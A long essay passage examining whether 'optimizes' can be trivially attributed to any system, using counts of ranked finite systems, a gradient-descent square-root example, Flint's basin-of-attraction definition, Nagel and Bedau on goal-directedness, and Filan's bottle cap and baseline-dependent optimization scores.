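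To count the systems that pass, add one extra point and draw a line to it from each resting state. Then draw a line from every other state to its successor. The result is a tree that connects all n + 1 points, and every such tree comes from exactly one system. Cayley's formula, a standard result in combinatorics, gives the number of trees on m labelled points as mᵐ⁻². So the share of systems that climb some ranking is

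$$\frac{(n+1)^{n-1}}{n^n}$$

For four states the share is 125 out of 256, or just under half. It falls to 23.6 per cent for ten states and about 2.7 per cent for a hundred. For large n it is close to 2.72/n.

If someone fixes the ranking in advance, far fewer systems pass. With four states, the top state has to stay where it is, the next can stay or move to the top, the third has three options, and the bottom has four, so 24 of the 256 possible systems pass. With ten states, about 0.04 per cent of systems climb a given ranking.

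At most 24 of the 256 four-state devices implement a particular four-state automaton, and a particular ranking suits exactly 24, so specific claims about implementation and optimization are about equally restrictive. But all 256 devices implement *some* four-state automaton, since each device's own table of successors is one, whereas 131 of them climb no ranking at all. The claim that a finite system optimizes for something, even with the goal left unspecified, can therefore be false if it has to hold for states that did not occur.

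These percentages have two limitations. They are calculated as if every rule of succession were equally likely, but friction and cooling bring many real objects to rest, so the share of actual objects that pass is probably higher. The 125 also include the system in which no state ever changes. It satisfies the condition because it has no steps to check, and it fits all 24 rankings equally well, so saying that it climbs one of them is uninformative.

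### A clock that never repeats

The larger problem is the word "finite". The blinking lamp climbs no ranking by itself, but suppose we attach a clock that never repeats. The combined system has states such as "on at tick 1" and "off at tick 2". We can rank every state at a later tick above every state at an earlier one, and rank "on" above "off" within each tick. The lamp and clock together then climb this ranking from every state, including "off at tick 1", which may never have occurred. The same ranking works for anything else with such a clock attached, so all of these systems optimize for "later".

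This requires less than Chalmers' construction, which needs a dial as well as a clock. The dial provides starting points for formal states that the actual run never reaches. A ranking has no such states, so a clock is enough. The clock must not return to an earlier position, which rules out an ordinary twelve-hour clock. If it stopped, the lamp would keep blinking and the combined states would loop, so the clock must run forever or the describer must leave out whatever happens after it stops.

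As with the bare optimization argument, the triviality that returns is narrower than Putnam's, because we don't get to pick the ranking. A clock on the wall doesn't make a room warm up towards twenty degrees. Everything with a clock in it counts as optimizing for "later", so we can't use that goal to tell such things apart, but this doesn't threaten the claim that a particular thermostat optimizes for a particular temperature.

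Keeping the time out of the description of the state isn't enough to block the trick. It excludes the clock on the wall, but many ordinary processes also go one way and serve as clocks. The comments on Flint's essay about optimizing systems give three examples: a leaf turning yellow, a knife going dull, and a spaceship flying away from Earth.

The leaf passes the test without any tricks, because it moves up the ranking "yellower" from any shade of green and stays fully yellow until it falls. Saying that the leaf optimizes for yellow is informative, even if it sounds odd, because it is false of a plastic leaf and correctly predicts what a greener leaf would do. The counterfactual condition therefore rules out trivial attributions but still allows many informative ones that strike people as a misuse of the word "optimize". Dennett's complaint about the lectern applies to some of these, since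 "leaves turn yellow in autumn" predicts just as much.

Whether the knife climbs a ranking depends on what we include in the system. A knife in use gets steadily duller, so it climbs a ranking that puts duller states higher. If we add a cook with a whetstone, the knife goes from sharp to dull and back to sharp, and no ranking based on sharpness alone can rise throughout that cycle. But each sharpening permanently removes a little steel, so if our description includes the amount of steel in the blade, the system climbs a ranking that puts less steel higher. We can often find a ranking that a system climbs by looking for a quantity that steadily decreases.

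If the spaceship coasts with its engines off, it never comes to rest. Ranking its states by distance from Earth doesn't work, because the condition also covers states that did not occur, and in some of those the ship is heading towards Earth and would come nearer before moving away. We can instead rank states by how far along its course the ship is, measured from its closest approach to Earth. This number increases from every state in which the ship is moving, so this slightly cleverer ranking meets the condition even though the obvious one does not.

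### Different inputs, different starts

The ship also differs from the leaf in that it climbs without converging. Two leaves that start as different shades of green both end up yellow, but two ships that set out on parallel courses a kilometre apart stay a kilometre apart. Many people would want convergence from an optimizer, because a system that heads for a target should reach it from more than one starting point.

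This is where the two attributions differ most. Chalmers' repair works because a rich computation requires different inputs to lead to different states, whereas convergence requires different starts to lead to the same end. A system can still do much of one without giving up the other. In the turnstile, a coin and a push lead to different states, but one coin leaves it unlocked whichever state it started in.

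A device that records whether it has received an odd or an even number of coins behaves differently. Two such counters that start out in different states and then receive the same coins will disagree forever. With the leaf and the clock with a dial, these machines cover all four combinations:

| | Different inputs lead to different states | Different starts lead to the same end |
|---|---|---|
| Turnstile | Yes | Yes, after one coin or push |
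| Odd-even counter | Yes | No |
| Yellowing leaf | No | Yes |
| Clock with a dial | No | No |

So sensitivity and convergence are separate requirements, and one object can meet both. A thermostat has to respond differently to a cold room and a hot one so that both end up at twenty degrees. The two attributions differ only in what they require. A system that implements a rich computation must separate some inputs, though it may also merge states during the process. Convergence requires that different starting states end up the same, and the system may respond to their differences before they do.

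If a finite system has no inputs and no two of its states have the same successor, it climbs a ranking only if its state never changes. A path from any state must eventually repeat a state, and the first one repeated must be the starting state, since any other would have two predecessors. Every state therefore lies on a loop, and a loop of two or more states can't climb because it returns to where it began. Of the 24 four-state systems of this kind, only the one in which every state is its own successor climbs a ranking. Reversible computers are designed so that no two states have the same successor, and they can in principle run any ordinary program if they have enough memory for the extra records. A finite machine of that kind could carry out very complicated computations and still climb no ranking of its own states.

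Requiring convergence also rules out the trick of ranking by time. A system converges, in this sense, if it has a single resting state that it reaches from every starting state. Of the 256 four-state systems, 64 do this, and with n states the share is one in n. A clock that never repeats cannot converge, because it never rests. Adding a dial doesn't help, because a system that starts at position 2 stays at position 2. The record of inputs that let Putnam's argument handle the turnstile is a further obstacle to convergence, because it gives every history its own final state. So additions that let a describer find more computations in an object tend to stop the object from converging.

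A describer can still recover convergence by choosing a set of states as the target, rather than a single state. A single state is a strict target, since even a room at twenty degrees can be in many states that differ in the positions of the molecules. But if a target can be a set, "any state after noon" also qualifies, and a clock that never repeats reaches that set from every earlier state and never leaves.

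## A ball in a valley: directedness over time

A clock that never repeats reaches "any state after noon" from every earlier state, but that target includes almost all of the clock's states. If the clock has a first tick, the target excludes only finitely many states and includes infinitely many. A ball that starts anywhere on the slopes of a valley reaches a more specific target, the bottom.

Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that moves toward a much smaller target set from anywhere in its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed.

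For the ball, the basin is every place in the valley and the target is the lowest point. If someone knocks the ball sideways while it rolls, it still finishes at the bottom. If the valley has several hollows, the target set contains all of them, and a knock may change which one the ball settles in. But a ball outside the valley rolls somewhere else, and a cube might not roll at all.

Friction keeps turning the ball's energy into heat, so its total energy, from height and motion together, keeps falling. If we rank states with less total energy higher, the ball keeps moving up the ranking. This doesn't work if we rank states by height alone, because a ball that starts a metre up one side may roll through the bottom and 80 centimetres up the other. Without friction, the ball would roll back and forth forever instead of settling at a point determined by the valley's shape.

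A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because moving the ball only gives it a new starting place, and the definition already covers every starting place in the basin. This is correct for any disturbance that changes the system's state but not its laws. Recovery from such a disturbance is the counterfactual condition from the previous section, plus convergence on a small set. The reviewer's point does not apply to putting a wall across the slope, because that changes the valley itself.

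Flint contrasts the ball with two examples that are not optimizing systems. On a billiard table with the balls in motion, moving one ball a few inches will probably change where they all stop, so the table doesn't tend toward any small set of arrangements. A satellite is much less sensitive to small changes, but if something nudges it into a new orbit, it has no tendency to return to the old one.

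Later in the essay he gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into, and puts the whole loop in the target set. His first verdict was better, because nearby paths converge on a stable limit cycle, whereas an undisturbed satellite in a slightly higher orbit stays there.

### The square root of two

The same behaviour occurs in a short computer program. To find the square root of two, *The ground of optimization* minimizes (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2. The program starts with a guess, works out the slope of this function there, and moves the guess a little way downhill. The slope is 4x(x² − 2), so with a step size of 0.05 the rule is

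$$x_{\text{next}} = x - 0.05 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

The program starts at 1.0, where the slope is −4, so its next guess is 1.2. Suppose someone overwrites the guess with 2.0 after the third step. The slope at 2.0 is 16, so the program subtracts 0.8 and arrives at 1.2 again.

| Step | Left alone | Overwritten with 2.0 after step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 1.334 | 1.334 |
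| 3 | 1.393 | 1.393, then 2.000 |
| 4 | 1.410 | 1.200 |
| 5 | 1.413 | 1.334 |
| 6 | 1.414 | 1.393 |

The interference delays the program by three steps but does not change where it ends up. Close to the answer, each step cuts the remaining error to about a fifth. Flint points out that most software does not recover like this. If we overwrite a variable that a web server is using, we should expect a wrong answer or a crash.

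The program also fails to reach √2 from some first guesses, although Flint says the first guess can be any number. With a step of 0.05, it reaches √2 from any starting point between 0 and √7, about 2.646. From 0 it never moves, because the slope there is zero. From 3 it jumps to −1.2 and then settles at −√2, the other number whose square is two. From 4 it goes to −7.2, then to about 64.6, then to below −50,000. His own step size of 0.001 raises the upper limit to about 15.9, but a first guess of −1 still leads to −√2.

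These limits are evidence against the triviality argument because nobody chose them. Redescribing the program cannot make it seek √2 from a start of 3.

The general reason is that recovery requires different states to lead to the same state. The guesses 1.0 and 2.0 share the successor 1.2. If we rename all the guesses, giving different guesses different names, the new names for 1.0 and 2.0 will still share a successor. If two states never lead to a common state, no one-to-one renaming will make them do so. For example, two odd-even counters that start in different states will stay in different states under any such renaming.

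The describer could wait until after 12:07 to rank the rock's seven minutes, but here has to predict correctly what will happen to a guess that somebody else is about to type in. One important loophole remains, because the describer can still manufacture convergence by giving different states the *same* name, as Putnam did when he joined four of the rock's interval states into one.

### Torpedoes, pendulums and purpose

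Philosophers argued about this kind of directedness long before anyone applied it to optimization. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to describe purposes in machines and animals without supposing that a future goal causes present behaviour. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event.

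They admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague, but used examples to show that the distinction is still useful. A torpedo that seeks its target is intrinsically purposeful. A clock is not, although someone designed it for a purpose, because its movement has no specific final condition. Their more precise notion was negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next.

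The square-root program works this way, since its correction depends on how far x² is from 2. When it starts at 4, it overshoots its target, corrects too strongly and swings wider each time, which is the defect Rosenblueth and colleagues describe in a badly damped machine.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition of purpose was far too broad. He had a point, because a clock that runs down does so at some moment and in some room, and therefore reaches a definite correlation with other events and objects. If that is enough for a goal, we can always find a goal after the event, and optimization triviality returns. The definition can also be too narrow, since it excludes a man's search for matches in a drawer that has none, where no final correlation with the matches is possible.

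Rosenblueth and colleagues restricted purpose to active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy. They would therefore have excluded a ball rolling downhill without considering its goal, because its energy comes from having been higher up. But they also classified a bird's soaring flight as passive, so a vulture gliding back to its nest on rising air would have no purpose in doing so. The restriction seems to exclude too much.

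Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, tried to exclude such cases in a more principled way. Bedau describes Nagel's account in *Goal-directed systems and the good* and then argues against it. Nagel required a goal-directed system to be both plastic and persistent. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal. A standard example is the mechanism that keeps mammals' blood at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water, the muscles release it, and both rates change when the concentration drifts.

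But a marble in a bowl and a pendulum coming to rest are also plastic and persistent. Nagel accepted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would then count as goal-directed, which would make the notion superfluous. In his 1977 lectures "Teleology Revisited" he therefore added the condition that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

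His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. When the governor isn't connected to the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The two vary together in the working engine because of how an engineer connected the parts. In a pendulum, by contrast, physical law makes the force pulling the bob back depend on how far the bob has swung.

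Bedau tests several readings of the condition with more elaborate pendulums. If we require only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the local temperature alters its length. If we require two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies once we put a magnet under it. If the restoring force must depend on how the system is built, as it does in the governor, the marble qualifies too, because shattering the bowl removes the force. Yet none of these systems seems to have a goal.

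The last of these objections is the most damaging, because it applies to the version Nagel finally defended. A marble and a bowl can be separated without destroying either, just as a governor and an engine can. If we lift the marble out and set it on a table, the bowl stays intact, but the marble no longer returns to anything. The objection therefore doesn't depend on shattering the bowl.

Nagel's condition also depends on which laws we know. Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that no *known* law of nature may connect the variables, and that Nagel accepted this relativity as an honest reflection of the state of science. In 1961, Nagel had similarly noted that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He thought it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an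 objective basis. Because his condition changes with our knowledge of physics, it fails the independence test, however well it sorts the examples.

Bedau proposes that goal-directedness requires value, which pendulums lack. A marble in a bowl has no goal, but if the same marble and bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, because their behaviour would be good for the animal. The marble moves the same way in both cases. He argues that this value need not depend on an observer's interests, since water is good for a plant whether or not anyone cares about the plant.

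This may be right about goals, but it isn't needed for the triviality argument, because everyone in this dispute already agrees that the marble returns to the bottom of the bowl from many directions and would do so if we pushed it. They disagree about whether this tendency should be called a goal.

Searle observes that water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom by ingeniously seeking the line of least resistance. He regards this as a manner of speaking. He says the water has only "as-if" intentionality, and that if we took such descriptions literally, we would have to say that everything has a mind.

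Searle is surely right that the water isn't trying to do anything. An account like the one Perry provisionally adopted in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* would also exclude the water, because Perry tied purpose to an agent's expectation, and water expects nothing. But whether or not we describe the water as if it were trying, it gets to the bottom from a wide range of places on the hill, and goes round a rock if we put one in its way. Flint explicitly leaves intentions aside, so Searle's point is an objection only to the word "tries", not to Flint's definition.

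Searle's complaint about computation was more serious. He says that his wall runs WordStar only relative to someone who assigns 0s and 1s to it, which leaves us no plainer physical claim to make instead.

### A solver that takes no path

Some optimizers have no directedness over time. A commenter on Flint's essay described a program that differentiates a function symbolically and then finds the points where the slope is zero. For (x² − 2)², it would solve x(x² − 2) = 0 and get three candidates: 0, √2 and −√2. The function equals 4 at the first and 0 at the other two, so the program discards 0 and prints √2. It never gradually improves an estimate, and if someone overwrites the answer with 2.0 just before the last line, it prints 2.0 without correcting the error.

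The commenter thought it would be very surprising if optimization required time, because an optimization problem, such as "Find the x that makes this smallest," is stated without reference to time. Yudkowsky's measure depends only on the outcome, so it gives the two programs the same score. If the baseline spreads answers evenly over the numbers from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.001, each program scores about 12 bits for finding √2 to three decimal places.

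One reply is that direct methods often contain iterative ones. For instance, the quadratic formula includes a square root, which a computer usually finds by successive approximation. The same commenter answered that the iteration then solves a subproblem, so it converges on something other than what the whole program is optimizing. That seems right, and in any case a program could look up the square root in a table instead.

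We could also enlarge the system to include a technician who runs the solver again whenever somebody tampers with the answer. The technician and the solver together return to √2. But this attributes the optimization to an arrangement that may not exist, and a solver that runs once, on a computer that someone then switches off, has still solved the problem.

It is better to accept that "optimize" has a second use, for finding the solution to a stated problem, which Flint's definition doesn't capture. Requiring convergence excludes some real optimizers, but the solver is no reason to count the rock or the broken cup as optimizers again. Somebody wrote down the solver's function before the program ran, so nobody had to infer the target from the outcome.

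### Are attractors too dull?

Nagel's worry about pendulums has reappeared in discussions of optimization. *Defining optimization* notes that almost any definition will count a system with an attractor (a set of states that draws in nearby ones) as optimizing when it starts in the attractor's basin. People are interested in optimization because it is surprising or impressive, and a ball rolling downhill is neither. Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimizers and holds that the more interesting ones are agents.

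Flint accepts it too. When a commenter asked whether adding a black hole to a galaxy would create a system that optimizes for a bigger black hole, he agreed. He treats optimization as a matter of degree, and illustrates this by adding to the valley a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the slope, the ball gets stuck behind it under gravity alone, but the robot lifts the ball over. The target is the same, and the system with the robot withstands more kinds of interference. It also has new weaknesses, since changing a single bit in the robot's memory could disable it.

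The reviewer who found the clause about disturbances redundant thought something other than degree was missing. An agent can steer many different environments towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, which requires learning, while the ball relies on one valley. This may well be the best description of what makes some optimizers interesting, but it concerns agency, and a system can have a direction without being an agent.

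A concept covering all equilibrium processes would still exclude many systems, although Nagel feared it would no longer distinguish anything. The satellite, the odd-even counter and the clock with a dial all fail to converge, as do most of the finite systems counted in the previous section. Where the concept does apply, we can use it to predict where the system is heading. "The marble will return to the bottom of the bowl" is dull, but someone who had never seen a bowl could use it to find the marble. Contrary to the triviality argument, then, an optimization attribution can be dull and still convey information.

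### Systems that can run backwards

Physics poses a deeper difficulty. The laws that govern particles are reversible to a very good approximation, so two different exact states of a closed system never lead to the same exact state. The previous section showed that a finite system like this cannot climb any ranking unless it never changes. If the ball, the valley and the air formed such a system, their exact states could not converge.

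Computation has no such difficulty. Take a device that holds two bits and flips the second whenever the first is 1. It sends 00 to 00, 01 to 01, 10 to 11, and 11 to 10. The second bit ends as 1 exactly when the two bits started different, so the device computes "exclusive or". Each state has a different successor, so the device can also run backwards. But 10 and 11 lead to each other, so no ranking of the states can strictly rise every time the state changes.

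The square-root program is not reversible as it stands, because both 1.0 and 2.0 lead to 1.2, and we can't tell from 1.2 which came before. A reversible computer can still run it by keeping a record of the earlier guesses. "1.2, after 1.0" and "1.2, after 2.0" are then different states, and they never merge. The guess still converges, but the full state, which includes the record, does not, so we see the program recovering only if we ignore the record.

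Ignoring part of a system is a form of coarse-graining, but no exact coarse-graining of a finite reversible system can change and then settle. A coarse-graining is exact if it groups the states so that the current group always determines the next one. Every state has a predecessor, so every group follows some group. Since there are finitely many groups, no two can share a successor, and the groups cycle as the states do. An exact summary of the system therefore converges only if it never changes. To describe the ball as settling, we need a summary that is usually but not always true.

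Imagine a toy version with 1,000 states in a single loop. We describe ten consecutive states as "ball on the slope" and the other 990 as "ball at the bottom". From anywhere on the slope, the ball gets to the bottom within ten steps and stays there for 990. Then it goes back up. For a real ball, the wait would be far too long for this exception to matter in practice. *Defining optimization* similarly concludes that in ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over all the available states, optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory.

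Flint also requires a small target, but if we count exact states, the toy's target is 99 times as large as its slope. The mismatch is far larger for a real ball. When a one-kilogram ball comes to rest a metre lower down, it leaves about 9.8 joules of heat in its surroundings. At room temperature, this multiplies the number of exact states compatible with our description by roughly 2 to the power of 3.4 × 10²¹. Narrowing the ball's location from "somewhere in a valley ten metres square" to "on this square centimetre" divides the number of positions by only a million, a reduction of about 20 bits. The target is therefore small only if we count the ball's positions and ignore the exact states of its surroundings.

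A commenter on *The ground of optimization* argued on these grounds that no closed physical system satisfies the definition, giving the example of a mushroom growing in a sealed box. There are vastly more ways to arrange the atoms after the mushroom has grown than before. The objection is strong against the definition as written, because Flint asks for physically closed systems and describes their configurations as arrangements of atoms. He himself excludes the universe as a whole because its states of maximum entropy take up almost the entire basin.

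Flint discusses entropy, since every sealed system eventually runs down, and suggests adding either a time limit or an external source of power. A time limit deals with the running down, but it doesn't let different starting states converge, because a reversible system keeps them different however long it runs. An external source of power is more promising if the system also has somewhere to release heat. A ball that can pass its energy to the ground is an open system, and its own position and speed do converge. The differences between its starting points remain in the motions of the ground, which we have left out of the system.

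A closed system that loses no information can implement a computation exactly, for every state. Convergence, however, requires losing information, either to an environment or through a description that omits details.

### Choosing what to describe

If convergence depends on what we leave out of the description, the describer again has a choice. Flint says a billiard table is not an optimizing system because it is not robust in any dimension, and he is right about the positions of the balls. But he also says that the balls eventually come to rest. Their speeds all go to zero from any starting motion, and if we push a ball, it stops again. If we describe the table only by the balls' speeds, it is as good an optimizing system as the ball in the valley.

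The satellite can also be described in more than one way. A commenter on Flint's essay passed on a colleague's point that air resistance and the pressure of sunlight slow a satellite down. If the target is a pile of scrap on the Earth's surface, a satellite in orbit is heading for it just as a ball heads for the bottom of a valley. Most satellites carry rockets that correct their orbits. These rockets are a disturbance if scrap is the target, but if we treat them as part of the system, the satellite returns to its chosen orbit and the disturbance is drag.

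If we can group states however we like, we can make almost anything converge in some sense. Two spaceships on parallel courses never get closer together, but if we record only whether a ship has passed Mars, both end up in the group "past Mars". We can also enlarge the basin without enlarging the target. Another commenter imagined adding dummy variables that the system resets to zero at every step. Ten one-bit variables multiply the number of starting states by 1,024, so the system appears to optimize more while doing nothing of interest.

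Putnam used this same freedom in describing the rock, but it is more limited here, because the physics determines the answer once the describer has chosen the question. No variables that still record the billiard balls' positions can make their final positions come out the same after a knock. Anyone who disagrees with Flint about the table can find out by experiment that he was right about the positions and wrong about the speeds.

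We can also require that the variables' current values be enough to predict their later values. From the ball's current position and speed, we can work out its position and speed a second later without tracking the heat in the ground. We can likewise work out the next square-root guess from the current one. A group of states assembled after watching the system would usually fail this requirement, as Putnam's groups did at 12:07. Facts about the system determine which variables pass, so the requirement does well on the independence test.

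The dummy bits still pass this test, because a bit that always becomes zero is perfectly predictable. The speeds of the billiard balls nearly pass too, although we need the positions to know when two balls will collide. One system may still have several good descriptions with different targets, and the physics doesn't determine which one somebody had in mind. It also doesn't determine how large a basin to credit the system with, and the number of bits depends on that size.

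## A capped bottle: the choice of baseline

Without a screw cap, the water in a bottle would evaporate or spill. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, by Filan, uses this example to criticize the view that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Filan treats Yudkowsky's measure as a version of this view. By this definition the cap optimizes very well, but according to Filan it is just a rigid object designed by an optimizer that wanted the water to stay in.

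Filan concedes that the cap doesn't refute Yudkowsky's full proposal, under which a system isn't an optimizer if a simpler description of it leaves out optimization. "A rigid object of this shape" is such a description of the cap. But Filan is uncomfortable with this defense, because a program that makes complicated mistakes should still count as an optimizer even if we can predict its mistakes from its code.

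So he adds a second example, his liver. The liver is hard to describe, and without it he would be dead and earning nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything else his liver could do that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver optimizes his bank balance.

### From 997 bits to none

We can quantify the cap's effect with simple arithmetic, which is not in Filan's post. Suppose the bottle holds 100 molecules of water vapour that move independently, and the room has 1,000 times the bottle's volume. We rank outcomes by how many molecules are in the bottle.

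If the baseline is the room with no cap, after the vapour has had time to spread, each molecule has one chance in 1,000 of being in the bottle. With the cap on, all 100 are inside, and the score is

$$-\log_2\left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{100} = 100\log_2 1000 \approx 997 \text{ bits}$$

If the baseline is the room with the cap on, all 100 molecules were certain to be inside, so the score is 0. The cap, the molecules and the ordering are the same in both cases. We therefore can't say how much the cap optimizes for keeping the water in until we say what we are comparing it with.

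The no-cap score also depends on factors unrelated to the cap. Doubling the size of the room adds 100 bits. If the comparison bottle has only just lost its cap, so that each molecule still has a 90 per cent chance of being inside, the score falls to about 15 bits.

The simple mapping account doesn't require a choice of baseline. We can apply it without asking what would have happened if the circuit weren't there. Chalmers' stricter account does depend on what the system would do from other states, but it still doesn't involve comparing what happens with the system to what would happen without it.

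### Flint's two answers

*The ground of optimization* answers both of Filan's examples. For the bottle cap, Flint takes both the basin of attraction and the target set to be all the arrangements in which the water molecules are in the bottle. Because the two sets are the same, the capped bottle fails his definition, just as the rock in its box did. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

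This gives the same verdict as the cap-on baseline, but for a different reason. Flint asks where the molecules could have started, not what the room would be like without the cap. An ideal dehumidifier that drains into the bottle shows the difference. It collects all 100 molecules wherever they start, and against the no-device baseline it scores 997 bits, the same as the cap. But if we scatter the molecules at random before putting the cap on, the cap traps only those that happen to be inside, usually none, and scores about a third of a bit on average.

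Flint's answer seems right for the cap. It also does well on the independence test, because whether a stray molecule comes back doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A commenter under Filan's post imagined a related case, a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on in many situations where an ordinary cap would come off, including some hostile ones.

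Flint doesn't say whether the liver is an optimizer, because he thinks the question is mistaken. The person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, since the person can overcome many obstacles to making money. But we generally can't divide such a system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is its true "engine of locomotion".

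This avoids the wrong answer, but sometimes the question has an answer. Flint himself says that when a robot moves a vase, the robot is the engine of optimization. So we still need to know why the liver is different.

Part of the explanation is that removing something measures how *necessary* it is. Suppose a person would have the same one in 1,024 chance of reaching a certain bank balance without a working liver, without a heart, or without lungs. Each of these organs then scores 10 bits for the balance. Each also scores well for every book the person reads, because the person needs all three to stay alive. The removal test can't identify what the liver in particular does, whatever numbers we choose.

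Commenters on Filan's post suggested better tests. One proposed that the liver affects the bank balance only through its effect on health, so we should call it a health optimizer. Another asked what the liver can sense. It responds to the contents of the blood, which are a very poor guide to the bank balance. Both tests seem promising, and both need facts about how the parts interact, which we can't get just by comparing a person with a liver to a person without one.

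A third commenter wanted to keep the comparison but conclude only that the cap and the liver are "downstream from" an optimizer. The reply was that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, presumably because there would be no Holiday Inns without the crust.

### Candidates for the baseline

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post comparing several ways to score optimization, assumes a "default distribution" that represents our beliefs about the outcome if we don't act, or if we take some default action. The follow-up, *Optimisation Measures*, allows this baseline to be either the state of affairs before we optimize or a counterfactual world in which we don't. The two can give very different scores. In a room already at twenty degrees, a thermostat scores almost nothing compared with the state beforehand, but it may score well compared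 with the same room left unheated on a winter night.

*Measuring Optimization Power* permits a simple count of outcomes. The result depends on what we count as one outcome, so the count is less neutral than it sounds. Each of the first four baselines below treats some set of possibilities as equally likely.

| Baseline | Score for all 100 molecules inside |
|---|---|
| Each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the room | 997 bits |
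| Each molecule is as likely to be in the bottle as outside it | 100 bits |
| Every number of molecules in the bottle, from 0 to 100, is equally likely | 6.7 bits |
| "All inside" and "not all inside" are equally likely | 1 bit |
| The cap comes from a box in which nine caps in ten fit | 0.15 bits |
| The cap is on | 0 bits |

Counting outcomes can also give a high score to a system that does nothing. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break. If we rank the lawful outcome first, every system looks like a very strong optimizer. With 1,023 ways to break the laws, for example, the lawful outcome is the best of 1,024, so a stone scores 10 bits.

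Removing the supposed optimizer avoids this problem, because the laws of physics hold whether or not the stone is there. But this baseline, which overrates the cap and the liver, can also underrate a real optimizer, as Filan showed in a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The post adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which someone freely decides to shoot a man, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to do it if she hadn't. In Filan's version, he is playing Go well and doesn't know that the master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan vanished or started to play badly, Shin would take over and play better.

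Removing Filan therefore makes his side *more* likely to win. If Shin would win 99 games in 100, Filan's win scores less than 0.02 bits. If his replacement instead moved at random and won one game in 1,000, the same win would score about 10 bits. Filan takes the case as another refutation of definitions that rely on removal, and it does seem to refute them, because he was choosing moves in order to win whether or not Shin was there.

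One commenter was less convinced, arguing that if the goal is for Filan's side to win, then failing to hand the game to Shin is a failure to optimize. But the commenter agreed that the measure should allow for Filan's ignorance, and suggested calculating the probabilities from the player's own beliefs. In the commenter's example, Alice has spent her life in a room with a button. Everyone has given her excellent evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them, and she presses it often. If we judged only by results, we would say she wants to destroy paintings. If we instead consider all the worlds in which she would have received that evidence, the button usually creates paintings, and her behaviour makes sense.

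This requires us to know what Alice believes. Otherwise we have to use one set of prior beliefs for everybody, and anyone who starts from different beliefs will look silly. We also can't use a bottle cap's beliefs as its baseline, because it has none.

Using a default action as the baseline raises a similar difficulty, since the cap can do only one thing. Even for an agent with choices, it may be unclear what "doing nothing" means. A driver who does nothing might let go of the wheel or hold it still. One critic of Yudkowsky's measure imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but if we count possible worlds, pressing the first counts as far more optimization power. If the baseline is a random choice between the two buttons, the best possible world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0.

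The remaining candidate for the baseline is what some observer expects. Suppose we drop probes on a planet hidden under cloud, and they land in a crater and roll to the bottom. If we had expected level ground, and the crater floor takes up a thousandth of the crater's area, this outcome scores about 10 bits. Someone with a map of the crater would have expected it, so for them it scores 0.

A rocket that brings samples from the planet back to Earth also seems to optimize less the better we understand it. If the baseline spreads the samples evenly over a region a trillion times the size of the landing zone, a safe landing scores about 40 bits. If we take the fuel into account, and one in a thousand of the paths the fuel allows ends in the landing zone, the score is 10 bits. Someone who has read the flight program and trusts it would give the landing almost no bits.

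### When we know the optimizer is there

This is a puzzle because a good optimizer is supposed to hit a small target reliably. If "small" means improbable, how can the target be small once we know that something will hit it?

Garrett Baker raised a version of this objection in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. He thought it strange that learning about an agent's inner workings should make its results less optimized. It would also follow that an optimization algorithm you wrote yourself isn't one, because you know where it will end up. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made a similar point about checkers. A program can now play provably correct checkers from the usual starting position, so by this reasoning playing checkers requires no optimization power.

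Alex Altair, who has drafted a formal account of optimization, answered Baker that the baseline assumes there is no optimizer. We can make this assumption even when we know there is one, because we are only asking how surprising the result would be in that case. By this measure, the checkers program counts as an optimizer however well we understand it, because it plays far better than someone choosing legal moves at random.

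Baker still objected that if you know everything, nothing will ever be an optimizer. He compared the proposal to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair replied that optimization is defined as a system's state moving up an ordering, and that Yudkowsky's formula measures optimization without defining it, much as length measures how much of an object there is without defining "object".

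Altair is right that a measure need not be a definition. But under his reply, the definition depends only on the ordering, which is where the triviality argument started. If any ordering is allowed, the broken cup meets the definition, and the baseline only determines how many bits we assign to it.

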